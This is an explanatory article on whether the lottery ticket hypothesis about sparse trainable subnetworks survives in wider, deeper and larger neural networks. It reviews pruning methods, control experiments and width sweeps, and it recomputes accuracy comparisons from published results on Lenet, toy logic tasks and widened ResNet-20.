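# Do lottery tickets survive scale? Tests of sparse subnetworks in wider, deeper and larger networks

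## The lottery ticket experiment and what holding at scale means

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large neural network contains, before training begins, a much smaller network that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* after experiments on small image datasets, with networks of at most 20 million weights. Researchers have since tried the experiment on wider, deeper and much larger networks, but *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed scalability among the open issues.

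If large networks contain small trainable ones, and someone finds a way to identify them early with little computation, developers could avoid much of the computation needed to train the large networks. Such subnetworks may also help explain why large networks train so well, since Frankle and Carbin conjectured that a bigger network gives training more subnetworks in which it might find a good one.

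### The pruning loop

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. The weights start at random values. Training runs labelled examples through the network in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each adjustment is a step, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. A network with all its weights in place is called dense.

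Pruning removes weights by fixing them at zero. The mask is a list with one entry per weight, 1 if the weight is kept and 0 if it is removed. Density is the fraction of weights kept and sparsity is the fraction removed, so a network at 10% density is at 90% sparsity.

Engineers had pruned trained networks for decades, often cutting 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But when they gave the pruned network fresh random weights and trained it from the start, it usually did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin changed the starting point. They gave each surviving weight the value it had held before training. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP), runs as follows:

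1. Give a dense network random starting weights, and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Rank the remaining weights by magnitude, meaning distance from zero, and remove the smallest 20%.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop at the desired density.

Each round keeps four-fifths of the remaining weights, so the density after $k$ rounds is $0.8^k$. Three rounds leave 51% of the weights, ten leave about 11%, and twenty leave about 1%. *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula to label its pruned networks. Only the mask carries over from one round to the next, because step 4 discards the trained values.

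Removing 20% per round is a compromise. Frankle and Carbin found that removing 10% or 20% at a time preserved accuracy down to smaller sizes than removing 40% or more, and 20% reaches a given size in about half as many rounds as 10%. In small networks, they pruned every layer at a set rate. VGG-19 is a deeper image network whose first layer has 1,728 weights and whose last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. Pruning its layers at equal rates turned the small ones into bottlenecks, so Frankle and Carbin ranked all the convolutional weights together.

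One-shot pruning trains the network once and cuts straight to the target density. It finds tickets, but the iterative loop finds smaller ones. Some of the biggest image experiments used one-shot pruning to save computation, so their results come from a less thorough search than those of the small experiments.

The full loop takes a lot of training. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) reports that reaching roughly 90% sparsity takes 11 rounds, or 1,760 epochs if each round takes 160. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports 3,058 epochs for IMP with rewinding on ResNet-20, a small image network, at 1.44% density, against 160 to 320 for the other methods in its comparison. The loop shows that a small network would have been enough, but only after all this training, so it does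 not itself save compute. It is still the standard procedure. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) uses the original statement of the hypothesis and describes the same loop with the same typical pruning rate of 20%.

### The formal claim, and what rewinding changes

Write $\theta_0$ for the random starting weights of a dense network. Trained from there with SGD, the network reaches its lowest error on held-out validation data at step $j$, with test accuracy $a$. Now take a mask $m$ and train only the weights it keeps, from the same starting values, $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose this subnetwork reaches its lowest validation error at step $j'$ with accuracy $a'$. The hypothesis predicts that some mask exists for which

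$$a' \ge a, \qquad j' \le j, \qquad \|m\|_0 \ll |\theta|.$$

The subnetwork is at least as accurate as the dense network, needs no more training, and has far fewer weights ($\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, $|\theta|$ all the weights). A subnetwork that meets the accuracy condition is a matching subnetwork, and the mask together with its starting weights is a winning ticket. Frankle and Carbin's simplest case was Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Tickets at 21% density reached their lowest validation error 38% sooner than the dense network did. Tickets stayed more accurate than the dense network until density fell to 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, where their accuracy was about the same.

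The claim is that a mask exists, and IMP is one way of looking for it. A successful search therefore confirms the claim for that network, but a failed one leaves open whether a better search would have succeeded. The formula also doesn't specify how many "far fewer" is, and in practice nobody applies $a' \ge a$ exactly. Ma and colleagues allow a drop of 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, and 1.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Other groups allow 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Some disagreements about whether tickets exist are partly due to these different margins.

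Step 4 of the loop has two forms. Resetting returns the surviving weights to their values at step 0, as in the original experiment. Rewinding returns them to their values at a later step $k$, still early in training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the distinction in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* because resetting had failed on deeper networks. Let $W_k$ be the dense network's weights at step $k$. Their restated hypothesis is that if the dense network reaches accuracy $a^*$ in $T^*$ steps, there is a step $k$ much smaller than $T^*$, and a mask $m$, such that the subnetwork $m \odot W_k$ reaches at least $a^*$ in at most $T^* - k$ further steps.

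This is a weaker claim. The weights at step $k$ are no longer a random draw, because they come from training the whole dense network, so a rewound subnetwork that succeeds is not evidence of lucky initial values. The same group later stopped calling such subnetworks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead. Researchers also rewind to different points. Rosenfeld and colleagues go back to epoch 10, and Arora and Teuscher go back to step 3,000, which is epoch 7.5 in their setting, so a result "with rewinding" needs its $k$ stated.

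### Two controls

Many dense networks have more weights than they need, so a pruned network matching its parent's accuracy is not very informative without two controls. Random reinitialization keeps the ticket's mask but draws new starting weights. If accuracy does not drop, the original values did not matter. Random pruning removes the same number of weights, chosen at random. If that network does as well as the ticket, it did not matter which weights were removed.

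Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) compared IMP with resetting against both controls in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. On Lenet at 3.5% density, the ticket scored 98.2%, close to the dense network's 98.3%, while the reinitialized ticket scored 97.5% and the randomly pruned network 96.7%. Even with new weights, the mask scored 0.8 points higher than a random one, and the original weights added another 0.7. On VGG-16, a convolutional network trained here with a lowered learning rate (smaller adjustments per step), the dense network scored 91.7%, the ticket at 5.5% density 91.6%, and the two controls 90.2% and 90.1%. With new weights, this mask did almost no better than a random one, so the ticket's advantage depended on combining the mask with its original weights.

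The controls also show how sparse a subnetwork must be for a test to be informative. In the same experiments, a sparsity counted as trivial if even random masks gave matching subnetworks at some rewinding step. The trivial range extended to about 20% sparsity for ResNet-20 and about 83% for VGG-16. Pruning VGG-16 by 80% without loss therefore shows that the network is oversized, but provides no evidence about lottery tickets.

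A stricter form of random pruning shuffles the mask within each layer, without changing how many weights the layer keeps. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues applied it to several methods that choose a mask before training. Shuffling the masks or drawing new starting weights left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so those methods had found only how many weights each layer should keep. Magnitude pruning after training loses accuracy under both treatments, which is good evidence that its masks hold information about individual connections.

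Even with both controls, a ticket may seem successful only because the dense network was poorly trained. Ma and colleagues repeated an early ResNet-20 experiment at a small learning rate. After about 78 epochs, the dense network reached 88.0% accuracy and the ticket 87.1%, close enough for the ticket to count as winning. After 160 epochs, the dense network reached 89.6% and the ticket only 87.4%. With a normal learning rate, the dense network reached 92.3%. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a ticket must match a well-trained dense network and clearly beat both its own reinitialized copy and a small dense network with the same number of weights. In 2021 they found no ticket that met the full definition, though some met a slightly looser version. They tested resetting and treated rewinding as a separate matter.

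### Several questions under one name

Saying that the hypothesis holds at scale can mean that large networks still contain matching subnetworks at sparsities where random masks fail. It can also mean that these subnetworks exist at initialization, which is the original hypothesis. A large network may well meet the first criterion but not the second. Neither criterion measures how much a ticket gains over the controls. If an advantage of three points in a small network shrank to a third of a point in a large one, the hypothesis would still hold but would lose most of its interest.

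Another question is whether the masks are reproducible. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, start by observing that a ticket's mask works poorly with any starting weights but its own. They suspect this happens because the units in a layer have no fixed order, so two training runs can build similar solutions with the units in different places. If masks from separate runs agree once the units are lined up, tickets reflect something about the task and the architecture; otherwise, each ticket may be an accident of its run.

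The remaining question is how many weights a ticket needs. It causes the most confusion because papers usually report the fraction of weights kept, not the number. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each layer turns one set of feature maps, or channels, into another. A layer with 3×3 filters has $9 \times c_{in} \times c_{out}$ weights, where $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. Doubling the width doubles both, so the layer has four times as many weights. Doubling the depth only roughly doubles the network's total number of weights.

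*Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) gives the sizes of a 40-layer network at four widths. The other columns below are calculated from these figures.

| Width multiplier | Weights in the dense network | Weights left at 90% sparsity | Sparsity that leaves 60,000 weights | Rounds of IMP to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 million | 60,000 | 90% | about 10 |
| 2 | 2.2 million | 220,000 | 97.3% | about 16 |
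| 4 | 8.9 million | 890,000 | 99.3% | about 22 |
| 8 | 35.7 million | 3.57 million | 99.8% | about 29 |

At equal sparsity, the widest subnetwork has sixty times as many weights as the narrowest, and six times as many as the whole dense network at width 1, so we would expect it to do well. Suppose instead that the sparsity a network can tolerate rises from 90% to 95% when its width doubles from 1 to 2. By the usual measure tickets have improved with scale, yet the ticket has grown from 60,000 weights to 110,000. The accuracy a ticket must match also tends to rise with width, because each ticket is compared with its own dense parent and wider parents are usually more accurate. When Frankle and Carbin varied the size of Lenet, they found that whether larger networks held better tickets depended on whether they judged a ticket by its accuracy, its speed of learning or the size at which it fell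 back to its parent's accuracy.

Comparing at equal weight count removes that problem but introduces another, because widening a network can improve its accuracy even when the number of weights stays the same. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 11.7 million weights and got 68.0% accuracy. Doubling the width raised the count to 45.7 million and the accuracy to 70.2%. When they randomly removed weights from the doubled network before training to bring the count back to 11.7 million, they still got 70.0%, without searching for a ticket or returning any weights to earlier values. A wide pruned network that beats a narrow dense one of equal size may therefore owe its lead to width alone, so testing a ticket requires comparing it with a random mask in the same wide network.

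## Width sweeps on small networks

Frankle and Carbin ran the first width sweep on Lenet, which takes little enough compute to train at many sizes. Lenet takes in the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, passes them through hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and has ten outputs, one for each possible answer. They made the hidden layers larger and smaller, keeping the 3:1 ratio, and ran IMP with resetting on each network. They left the rest of the recipe unchanged, training with Adam (a relative of SGD that adapts the size of its steps) for 50,000 steps per round and pruning the small output layer at half the usual rate. They plotted the results against the number of weights left, not the percentage, so that tickets of equal size from different networks can be compared directly.

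### A ticket of nearly constant size

At the same weight count, tickets from wider networks were more accurate. Tickets of equal size reached their lowest validation error after similar numbers of steps, though those from wider networks were marginally faster. Whatever the starting width, tickets fell back to the accuracy of their own dense network at about 9,000 to 15,000 weights.

If that range holds at every width, a ticket's share of its network must fall as the network grows. The table shows this for four networks with the 3:1 ratio, based on weight counts calculated from the layer sizes.

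| Units in the two hidden layers | Weights in the dense network | Density at 15,000 weights | Density at 9,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 50 | 125,600 | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| 300 and 100 | 266,200 | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 600 and 200 | 592,400 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 900 and 300 | 978,600 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Tickets keep about the same number of weights from the top row to the bottom, though sparsity alone would make them look nearly eight times better. The wide tickets also have to match the accuracy of slightly better parent networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues later fitted a formula to this kind of trade-off between width and density.

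Fladmark, Justesen and Sajjad (2023), in *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks*, repeated the sweep at equal sparsity with four Lenets, from the standard size up to 2,400 and 800 units, and pruned each for ten rounds. Tickets from wider networks were again more accurate. But by the same arithmetic as in the table, the tickets ranged from about 29,000 to 409,000 weights, and the largest had more weights than the unpruned standard Lenet. Fladmark and colleagues acknowledged that size probably contributed to the gain and suggested pruning every network to the same size.

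The figure of 9,000 to 15,000 also depends on the pruning method. In an early draft of their paper, Frankle and Carbin tried one-shot pruning on Lenets of several widths, and accuracy dropped off when about 150,000 weights remained. With iterative pruning, it held until tens of thousands remained. In both cases the drop came at nearly the same weight count for every width. When they instead defined the ticket as the subnetwork that learned fastest, again using one-shot pruning, its size grew from about 140,000 weights in the standard Lenet to about 200,000 in one with 600 units in its first layer. But its share of the network fell from about a half to about a third.

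Zhang and Papyan (2024), in *Sparsest Models Elude Pruning*, compared IMP with the smallest network that could do a task, which they chose to be small enough to search by trying masks directly. A four-layer network takes the two coordinates of a point and predicts which of two interlocking, square-cornered spirals the point lies on. Zhang and Papyan first looked for the smallest layer sizes that reached 95% accuracy, then tried masks within those sizes. The best network needed 30 non-zero parameters. The lottery ticket procedure, starting from layers of 16 units, needed 44, the best result among the nine pruning methods they tested.

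Zhang and Papyan also ran the pruning methods at widths from 3 to 256 units, and extra width made the methods worse at extreme sparsity. Methods that remove single weights failed to remove whole surplus units, and the few connections they kept often included some that led nowhere. A wide network contains the connection pattern of every narrower one, so the smallest adequate mask should not grow with width. If the tickets that IMP finds do grow, the first explanation to consider is that its search misses smaller ones. IMP may also miss smaller tickets in Lenet, where ticket size is nearly constant. To test whether their own search had merely hit on good starting weights, they gave its best starting weights to the pruning methods, which still did not find masks as sparse.

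### Better tickets or more units

Frankle and Carbin gave two explanations for the higher accuracy of wide tickets. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so training may find a better one. Alternatively, the ticket may benefit from the extra units, because a wide network pruned to 12,000 weights can spread them over more units than a narrow network has, in patterns the narrow network cannot form. Their sweep cannot separate these explanations, since widening a network increases both the number of subnetworks and the number of units.

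An early draft of Frankle and Carbin's paper isolates the effect of starting weights in a tiny experiment. The task is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two binary inputs is true. Two hidden units are enough to represent it, but only 17.6% of 1,000 two-unit networks with random starting weights trained to zero error. With ten hidden units, 92.9% did. Frankle and Carbin then trained ten-unit networks, removed two units at a time, and reset the remaining units to their starting weights after each round. In 79.4% of runs, both the ten-unit network and the final two-unit ticket reached zero error. These tickets had no more units than the networks that usually failed, so their advantage came from better starting weights. The search was easy, however, because ten units contain only 45 possible pairs.

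Luck of this kind also appears at much greater widths. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units to label strings of bits. The label depends on whether an odd or even number of a few relevant bits are on. The network has to find those bits, and no smaller group of them helps predict the label. Over roughly 200,000 training runs, wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. According to Edelman and colleagues, a unit's starting weights determine how many examples it needs to pick out the right bits, so a wider layer is more likely to include a few lucky units that can learn from the data available. This is good evidence that wider networks are more likely to start with lucky units. But the number of weights grew along with the width, so the result doesn't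 explain why a wide ticket beats a narrow one of equal size.

Random masks at a fixed weight count test the second explanation, because they involve no search. Besides the ImageNet networks described earlier, Golubeva and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, always with 3,970 weights. That is enough for a dense network with 5 hidden units, but less than 1% of the possible connections with 640. Accuracy rose from about 90% at width 5 to 96.3% at widths 80 and 160, and was lower at larger widths. The best networks kept more than 80% of the connections in the small output layer, and most of the connections removed were in the large first layer.

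The number of lottery tickets does not explain this gain, because a set of 3,970 weights has the same number of subsets whether it is spread over 5 units or 160. The wide and narrow networks differ in how their connections are arranged. Golubeva and colleagues saw a smaller gain, from about 90% to 92.7%, in a network with linear units, and concluded that the extra capacity of a wide non-linear network could not be the whole cause. That inference is a little shaky, because five linear units can pass on only five independent combinations of the pixels, which is few for telling ten digits apart, and widening the layer removes this limit too.

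On ImageNet, their sparse ResNet-18 did best at 2.8 times its normal width, reaching 70.66%. A dense network of that width, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.91%. Widening the network without adding weights therefore gave about nine-tenths of the dense network's improvement over the normal network's 68.0%. At four times the normal width, the sparse network scored 70.53% and the dense one 71.89%, so the share fell to about two-thirds. Accuracy on the training images was also falling by then, probably because the units had too few connections. *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2019) reports a similar gain for enlarged versions of ResNet-20, pruned before training to the weight count of the original. Widening the network seemed to help more than deepening it.

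So extra units could account for much of the advantage of Lenet's wide tickets. The original sweep cannot show how much, because it did not compare the tickets with random masks of equal size at each width.

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, studied why extra units help. Their simplest task uses a logical formula that is true when at least one of its eight clauses is true. Each clause is true when its four inputs are all on. A dense network with eight hidden units scored 78.7%. They split each unit in two, divided its incoming connections between the halves, and removed a few more weights to offset the additional outgoing ones. After further training, the network scored 88.7% with a random division and 99.4% with one that kept each clause's four inputs together.

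Their explanation is that a narrow network has to use the same unit for several clauses, which then interfere with each other. Spreading the connections over more units reduces this interference, even when the split is random. Knowing which connections belong together roughly doubled the gain in this example. On image tasks, splits based on groups of related features did no better than random ones, perhaps because the grouping method did not find the real features. The gains shrank as the networks widened.

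### Both effects in one toy model

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, compared tickets with random masks of equal size, again on logical formulas with four-input clauses. Their narrow network had 16 hidden units and 256 first-layer weights. The wide one had 32 hidden units, and a mask that kept half of its first-layer weights also left 256. They chose the ticket's mask by training the wide dense network and estimating how much damage removing each weight would do, rather than by ranking weights by magnitude.

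| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 units, dense | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 units, random mask | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 units, ticket reset to initialization | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 units, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% |
| 32 units, dense | 512 | 77.1% |

Doubling the number of units with a random mask added 2.9 points, choosing the mask by training added another 3.1, and rewinding made almost no difference. So on this task, Frankle and Carbin's two explanations each account for about half of the ticket's lead over the narrow network. The split is rough because each average has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points and the experiment covers only one step in width at a mild 50% sparsity.

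The comparison does not include the ticket's mask with new starting weights, but Bebchuk and Shavit have other evidence that the original values mattered. In their networks, a hidden unit responds to a clause through a pattern of signs across the clause's four inputs. Before sparse training, they counted the unit-clause pairings that were at most one sign away from such a pattern. About 37% of all pairings were this close under both ticket masks and random masks. But among the pairings that later formed a pattern, 69% had started close under the ticket's mask, against 55% under a random one. The ticket's promising starting points were no more common overall, but they were better matched to where the trained network formed its patterns, which is close to what the original hypothesis means by a lucky initialization.

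A separate sweep varied the hidden layer's width from 16 to 256 units, at 50% and 75% sparsity, with five rules for choosing the mask. At 16 units, the sparse networks could lose noticeable accuracy, especially at 75% sparsity, and some rules did better than others. By 128 units, and more clearly by 256, every rule gave nearly perfect accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a wide enough layer has so many usable units that any reasonable rule will select a workable set.

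This is plausible, but the sweep is weak evidence for it. Like Fladmark and colleagues' experiment, it compares networks at equal sparsity. The rules also can't be told apart once they all score near the maximum, and they might differ again at sparsities of 95% or more, which Lenet tolerates. None of the five rules used a random mask, so we don't know whether choosing the mask still helped at 256 units.

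Scores on most of these tasks are already near perfect, so a wider network has little room to improve. The standard Lenet, for example, classifies about 98% of digits correctly. The 9,000 to 15,000 weights in its tickets may be roughly what digit recognition requires, in which case a harder problem could need tickets that grow with the network. A result from Kong and colleagues suggests that task difficulty matters considerably. They trained classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. With the number of categories fixed, the benefit of splitting units faded as the classifier widened. When they added categories along with width, much more of the benefit remained. Large models usually get harder tasks and more data as they grow, so a gain that fades on a fixed small task may not fade for them.

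Most of these networks also have only one or two hidden layers, and resetting to step 0 works well in them. The experiments that widen the deeper ResNet-20 by a factor of up to sixteen have to vary the rewinding point as well as the width.

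## Widening ResNet-20 up to sixteen times

Adnan and colleagues widened ResNet-20 by factors of 4, 8 and 16 to find out why a ticket's mask fails with other starting weights. Their results can also be used to calculate how a ticket's advantage changes with width. ResNet-20's convolutional layers normally have 16, 32 or 64 channels, which become 256, 512 or 1,024 at sixteen times the width. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pruned it to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97% sparsity, and tried rewinding points from epoch 0 to epoch 100 of a 200-epoch run. Each accuracy is an average over three runs.

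### One mask, three sets of starting weights

To get the mask, they trained a dense network, A, and pruned it by 20% per round. Unlike in the standard loop, the surviving weights kept their trained values between rounds and trained for another 50 epochs. Adnan and colleagues then applied the finished mask to weights from epoch $k$ of a dense training run and trained the sparse network from there. They compared three combinations:

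- **Ticket:** the mask with network A's own weights from epoch $k$.
- **Naive mask:** the same mask with the epoch-$k$ weights of a second dense network, B, which started from different random values.
- **Permuted mask:** B's weights from epoch $k$ again, but with the mask rearranged to fit B's units.

At $k = 0$, the naive mask is the random reinitialization control. At larger $k$, B has also trained densely for $k$ epochs, so its weights have had as much early training as the ticket's. The ticket's only advantage is that its mask and weights come from the same network.

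At normal width these subnetworks do not match the dense network, so they are "tickets" only in a loose sense. On CIFAR-10, the ticket rewound to epoch 25 scored 92.3% at 80% sparsity and 89.3% at 97%, while the dense network scored 92.8%. The sparse networks also trained at a quarter of the dense network's learning rate, so comparisons among them are safer than comparisons with the dense network.

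There was no random pruning control. The naive mask is a stricter test than random pruning because it keeps the number of weights that pruning left in each layer. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests a ticket's weights and mask separately, drawing new weights in some runs and shuffling the mask in others. Tickets beat both controls, by the widest margin in a small image transformer.

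### Lining up the units

The permuted mask relies on permutation symmetry, which means that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orderings of the units at about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50. The random starting weights and the order of the training data determine which ordering a network ends up with.

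A mask, however, is a list of positions. If unit 3 detects vertical edges in network A and unit 12 does so in network B, A's mask keeps the connections unit 3 uses to detect them, but in B those positions belong to a unit with a different role.

Write $P_\ell$ for the matrix that reorders the units of layer $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ for the layer's weights. Reordering the units changes the weights and the mask in the same way:

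$$W'_\ell = P_\ell W_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top, \qquad m'_\ell = P_\ell\, m_\ell\, P_{\ell-1}^\top.$$

The left-hand factor reorders the layer's own units, and the right-hand factor keeps its inputs in step with the reordered layer before it. To choose $P_\ell$, Adnan and colleagues used activation matching. They trained A and B to the end, ran training images through both, and recorded each unit's output for each image. They then paired the units one to one so that the outputs were as similar as possible:

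$$P_\ell = \arg\min_{P} \left\| Z^B_\ell - P Z^A_\ell \right\|,$$

where $Z_\ell$ has a row for each unit and a column for each image. They worked through the network one layer at a time, starting from the input. The two networks do not learn identical features, so even the best pairing is approximate. The method also requires training a second dense network, so it can help explain why masks fail but does not make sparse training cheaper. Matching A to a version of B from epoch 5 saves much of that cost, and at normal width it still gave slightly higher accuracy than the naive mask.

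To check a pairing, they mixed the weights of the reordered A with those of B in different proportions. If similar features are in the same places, the mixture should work about as well as either network. The loss barrier measures how far it falls short:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_1) - \alpha L(\theta_2) \Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights. A barrier of zero means the loss never rises above the level expected from the two endpoints. Mixing the weights makes the units' outputs less varied, so Adnan and colleagues corrected for this before measuring the barrier. The barrier fell on both datasets as ResNet-20 widened. Ainsworth and colleagues had already seen this on CIFAR-10, where the barrier fell to zero in their widest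 ResNet-20.

### Gains in points of accuracy

The table gives test accuracies at 97% sparsity, the highest that Adnan and colleagues tried. All the sparse networks start from epoch 25 except the reset ticket, which starts from epoch 0.

| Dataset | Width | Ticket, reset | Ticket, rewound | Naive mask | Permuted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 86.03% | 89.27% | 85.70% | 86.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.00% | 94.89% | 92.69% | 94.12% |
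| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.54% | 95.87% | 94.49% | 95.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 95.19% | 96.14% | 95.29% | 95.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 51.10% | 56.92% | 49.49% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 69.06% | 74.08% | 69.06% | 71.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 73.97% | 78.65% | 73.76% | 76.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 77.49% | 81.06% | 77.19% | 79.30% |

The next table is derived from these accuracies. The first three results columns are differences in percentage points. The last two are error rates divided by the rewound ticket's error rate.

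| Dataset | Width | Gain from rewinding | Ticket's lead over naive | Ticket's lead over permuted | Error ratio, naive to ticket | Error ratio, permuted to ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.24 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1.89 | 2.20 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
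| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 5.82 | 7.43 | 5.04 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 5.02 | 5.02 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 4.68 | 4.89 | 2.27 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 3.57 | 3.87 | 1.76 | 1.20 | 1.09 |

As the network widens, the ticket's lead over the naive mask shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size on CIFAR-10 and to about half on CIFAR-100. Rewinding also helps less in wider networks, though it still adds 3.6 points on CIFAR-100 at the greatest width. The smallest lead in the table, 0.26 points over the permuted mask, is within the variation between runs.

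Widening the network does not make resetting the weights to their initial values more effective. When every network started from epoch 0, the ticket beat the naive mask on CIFAR-10 by only 0.43 points at normal width and 0.25 at sixteen times the width. At 95% sparsity and the greatest width, it scored slightly lower than the naive mask. On CIFAR-100 at 97% sparsity, its leads at the same two widths were 1.4 and 1.0 points. So at every width, most of the ticket's advantage comes from early training rather than from lucky initial values. The pruning procedure may exaggerate this result, since it never returned the weights to step 0 while choosing the mask.

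Early training helps only if the mask fits the network. At normal width, the naive mask gained almost nothing from rewinding. On CIFAR-10 it scored 85.6% from epoch 0, 85.7% from epoch 25 and 84.6% from epoch 100. This is probably because network A's early weights are already heading towards the solution that produced the mask. Adnan and colleagues found that repeated runs of one ticket reached very similar solutions. At 90% sparsity and normal width, two such runs disagreed on 3.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, against 10.7% for runs with permuted masks and different starting weights.

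Wider networks also seem to benefit from rewinding to earlier epochs. At 97% sparsity on CIFAR-10, rewinding to epoch 5 gave 61% of the epoch-25 gain at normal width, but 94% at four times the width. On CIFAR-100, the three wider networks had almost their full gain by epoch 10. Adnan and colleagues link this levelling off to stability to SGD noise, meaning that the order of the training data no longer determines which solution the network reaches.

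### Fewer errors left to remove

The ticket's advantage shrinks partly because wider networks are more accurate overall. On CIFAR-10, the ticket misclassifies 10.7% of test images at normal width and 3.9% at sixteen times that width. When there are fewer errors, avoiding the same share of them gains fewer percentage points.

The error ratios allow for this. On CIFAR-100, the naive mask makes about 1.2 times as many errors as the ticket at every width, so the ticket's advantage does not shrink relative to the errors that remain. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.43 and then falls to 1.22. If it had stayed at 1.33, the ticket would have led by about 1.3 points at the greatest width, rather than 0.85. Higher overall accuracy therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the fall in the ticket's lead from 3.57 points.

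The points are more useful for deciding whether a ticket is worth the effort of finding it. The ratio is a better measure of whether the mask and its own early weights still matter in a wide network, and by that measure they clearly do.

### Tickets of equal size

The comparison so far keeps sparsity fixed, so the tickets get much bigger as the network widens. The channel counts imply that ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights at normal width and 69 million at sixteen times that width. At 97% sparsity, the normal-width ticket keeps about 8,000 weights and the widest keeps 2.1 million, over seven times as many as the entire normal-width network.

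This makes 97% sparsity a much milder test for the wide network. With rewinding to epoch 25, the narrow ticket lost 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 when sparsity rose from 80% to 97%, while the widest ticket lost nothing. On CIFAR-100, the narrow ticket lost 10.7 points and the widest lost 1.3. The wide ticket may therefore have its small lead only because it has plenty of weights to spare.

Some pairs of tickets in the results have almost exactly the same number of weights. Doubling the width multiplies the number of weights by about four, so a network at 80% sparsity keeps about as many weights as one twice as wide at 95%. The table compares these pairs, again with rewinding to epoch 25. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

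| Dataset and weights kept | Width | Sparsity | Ticket | Naive mask | Permuted mask | Ticket's lead over naive | Permuted mask's lead over naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.86 million | 4 | 80% | 95.72% | 94.81% | 95.28% | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.86 million | 8 | 95% | 95.93% | 94.93% | 95.63% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 3.4 million | 8 | 80% | 96.12% | 95.63% | 95.89% | 0.49 | 0.26 |
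| CIFAR-10, 3.4 million | 16 | 95% | 96.12% | 95.57% | 96.12% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.86 million | 4 | 80% | 77.35% | 74.98% | 75.74% | 2.37 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.86 million | 8 | 95% | 79.24% | 75.53% | 77.80% | 3.71 | 2.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 3.4 million | 8 | 80% | 80.83% | 78.20% | 79.20% | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 3.4 million | 16 | 95% | 81.57% | 78.45% | 80.50% | 3.12 | 2.05 |

At equal size, the ticket's lead over the naive mask does not shrink with width in any of the four pairs. The changes are negligible on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the lead grows by 1.3 points in one pair and 0.5 in the other. This suggests that the gains shrink at fixed sparsity largely because wider networks keep more weights, rather than because of width itself.

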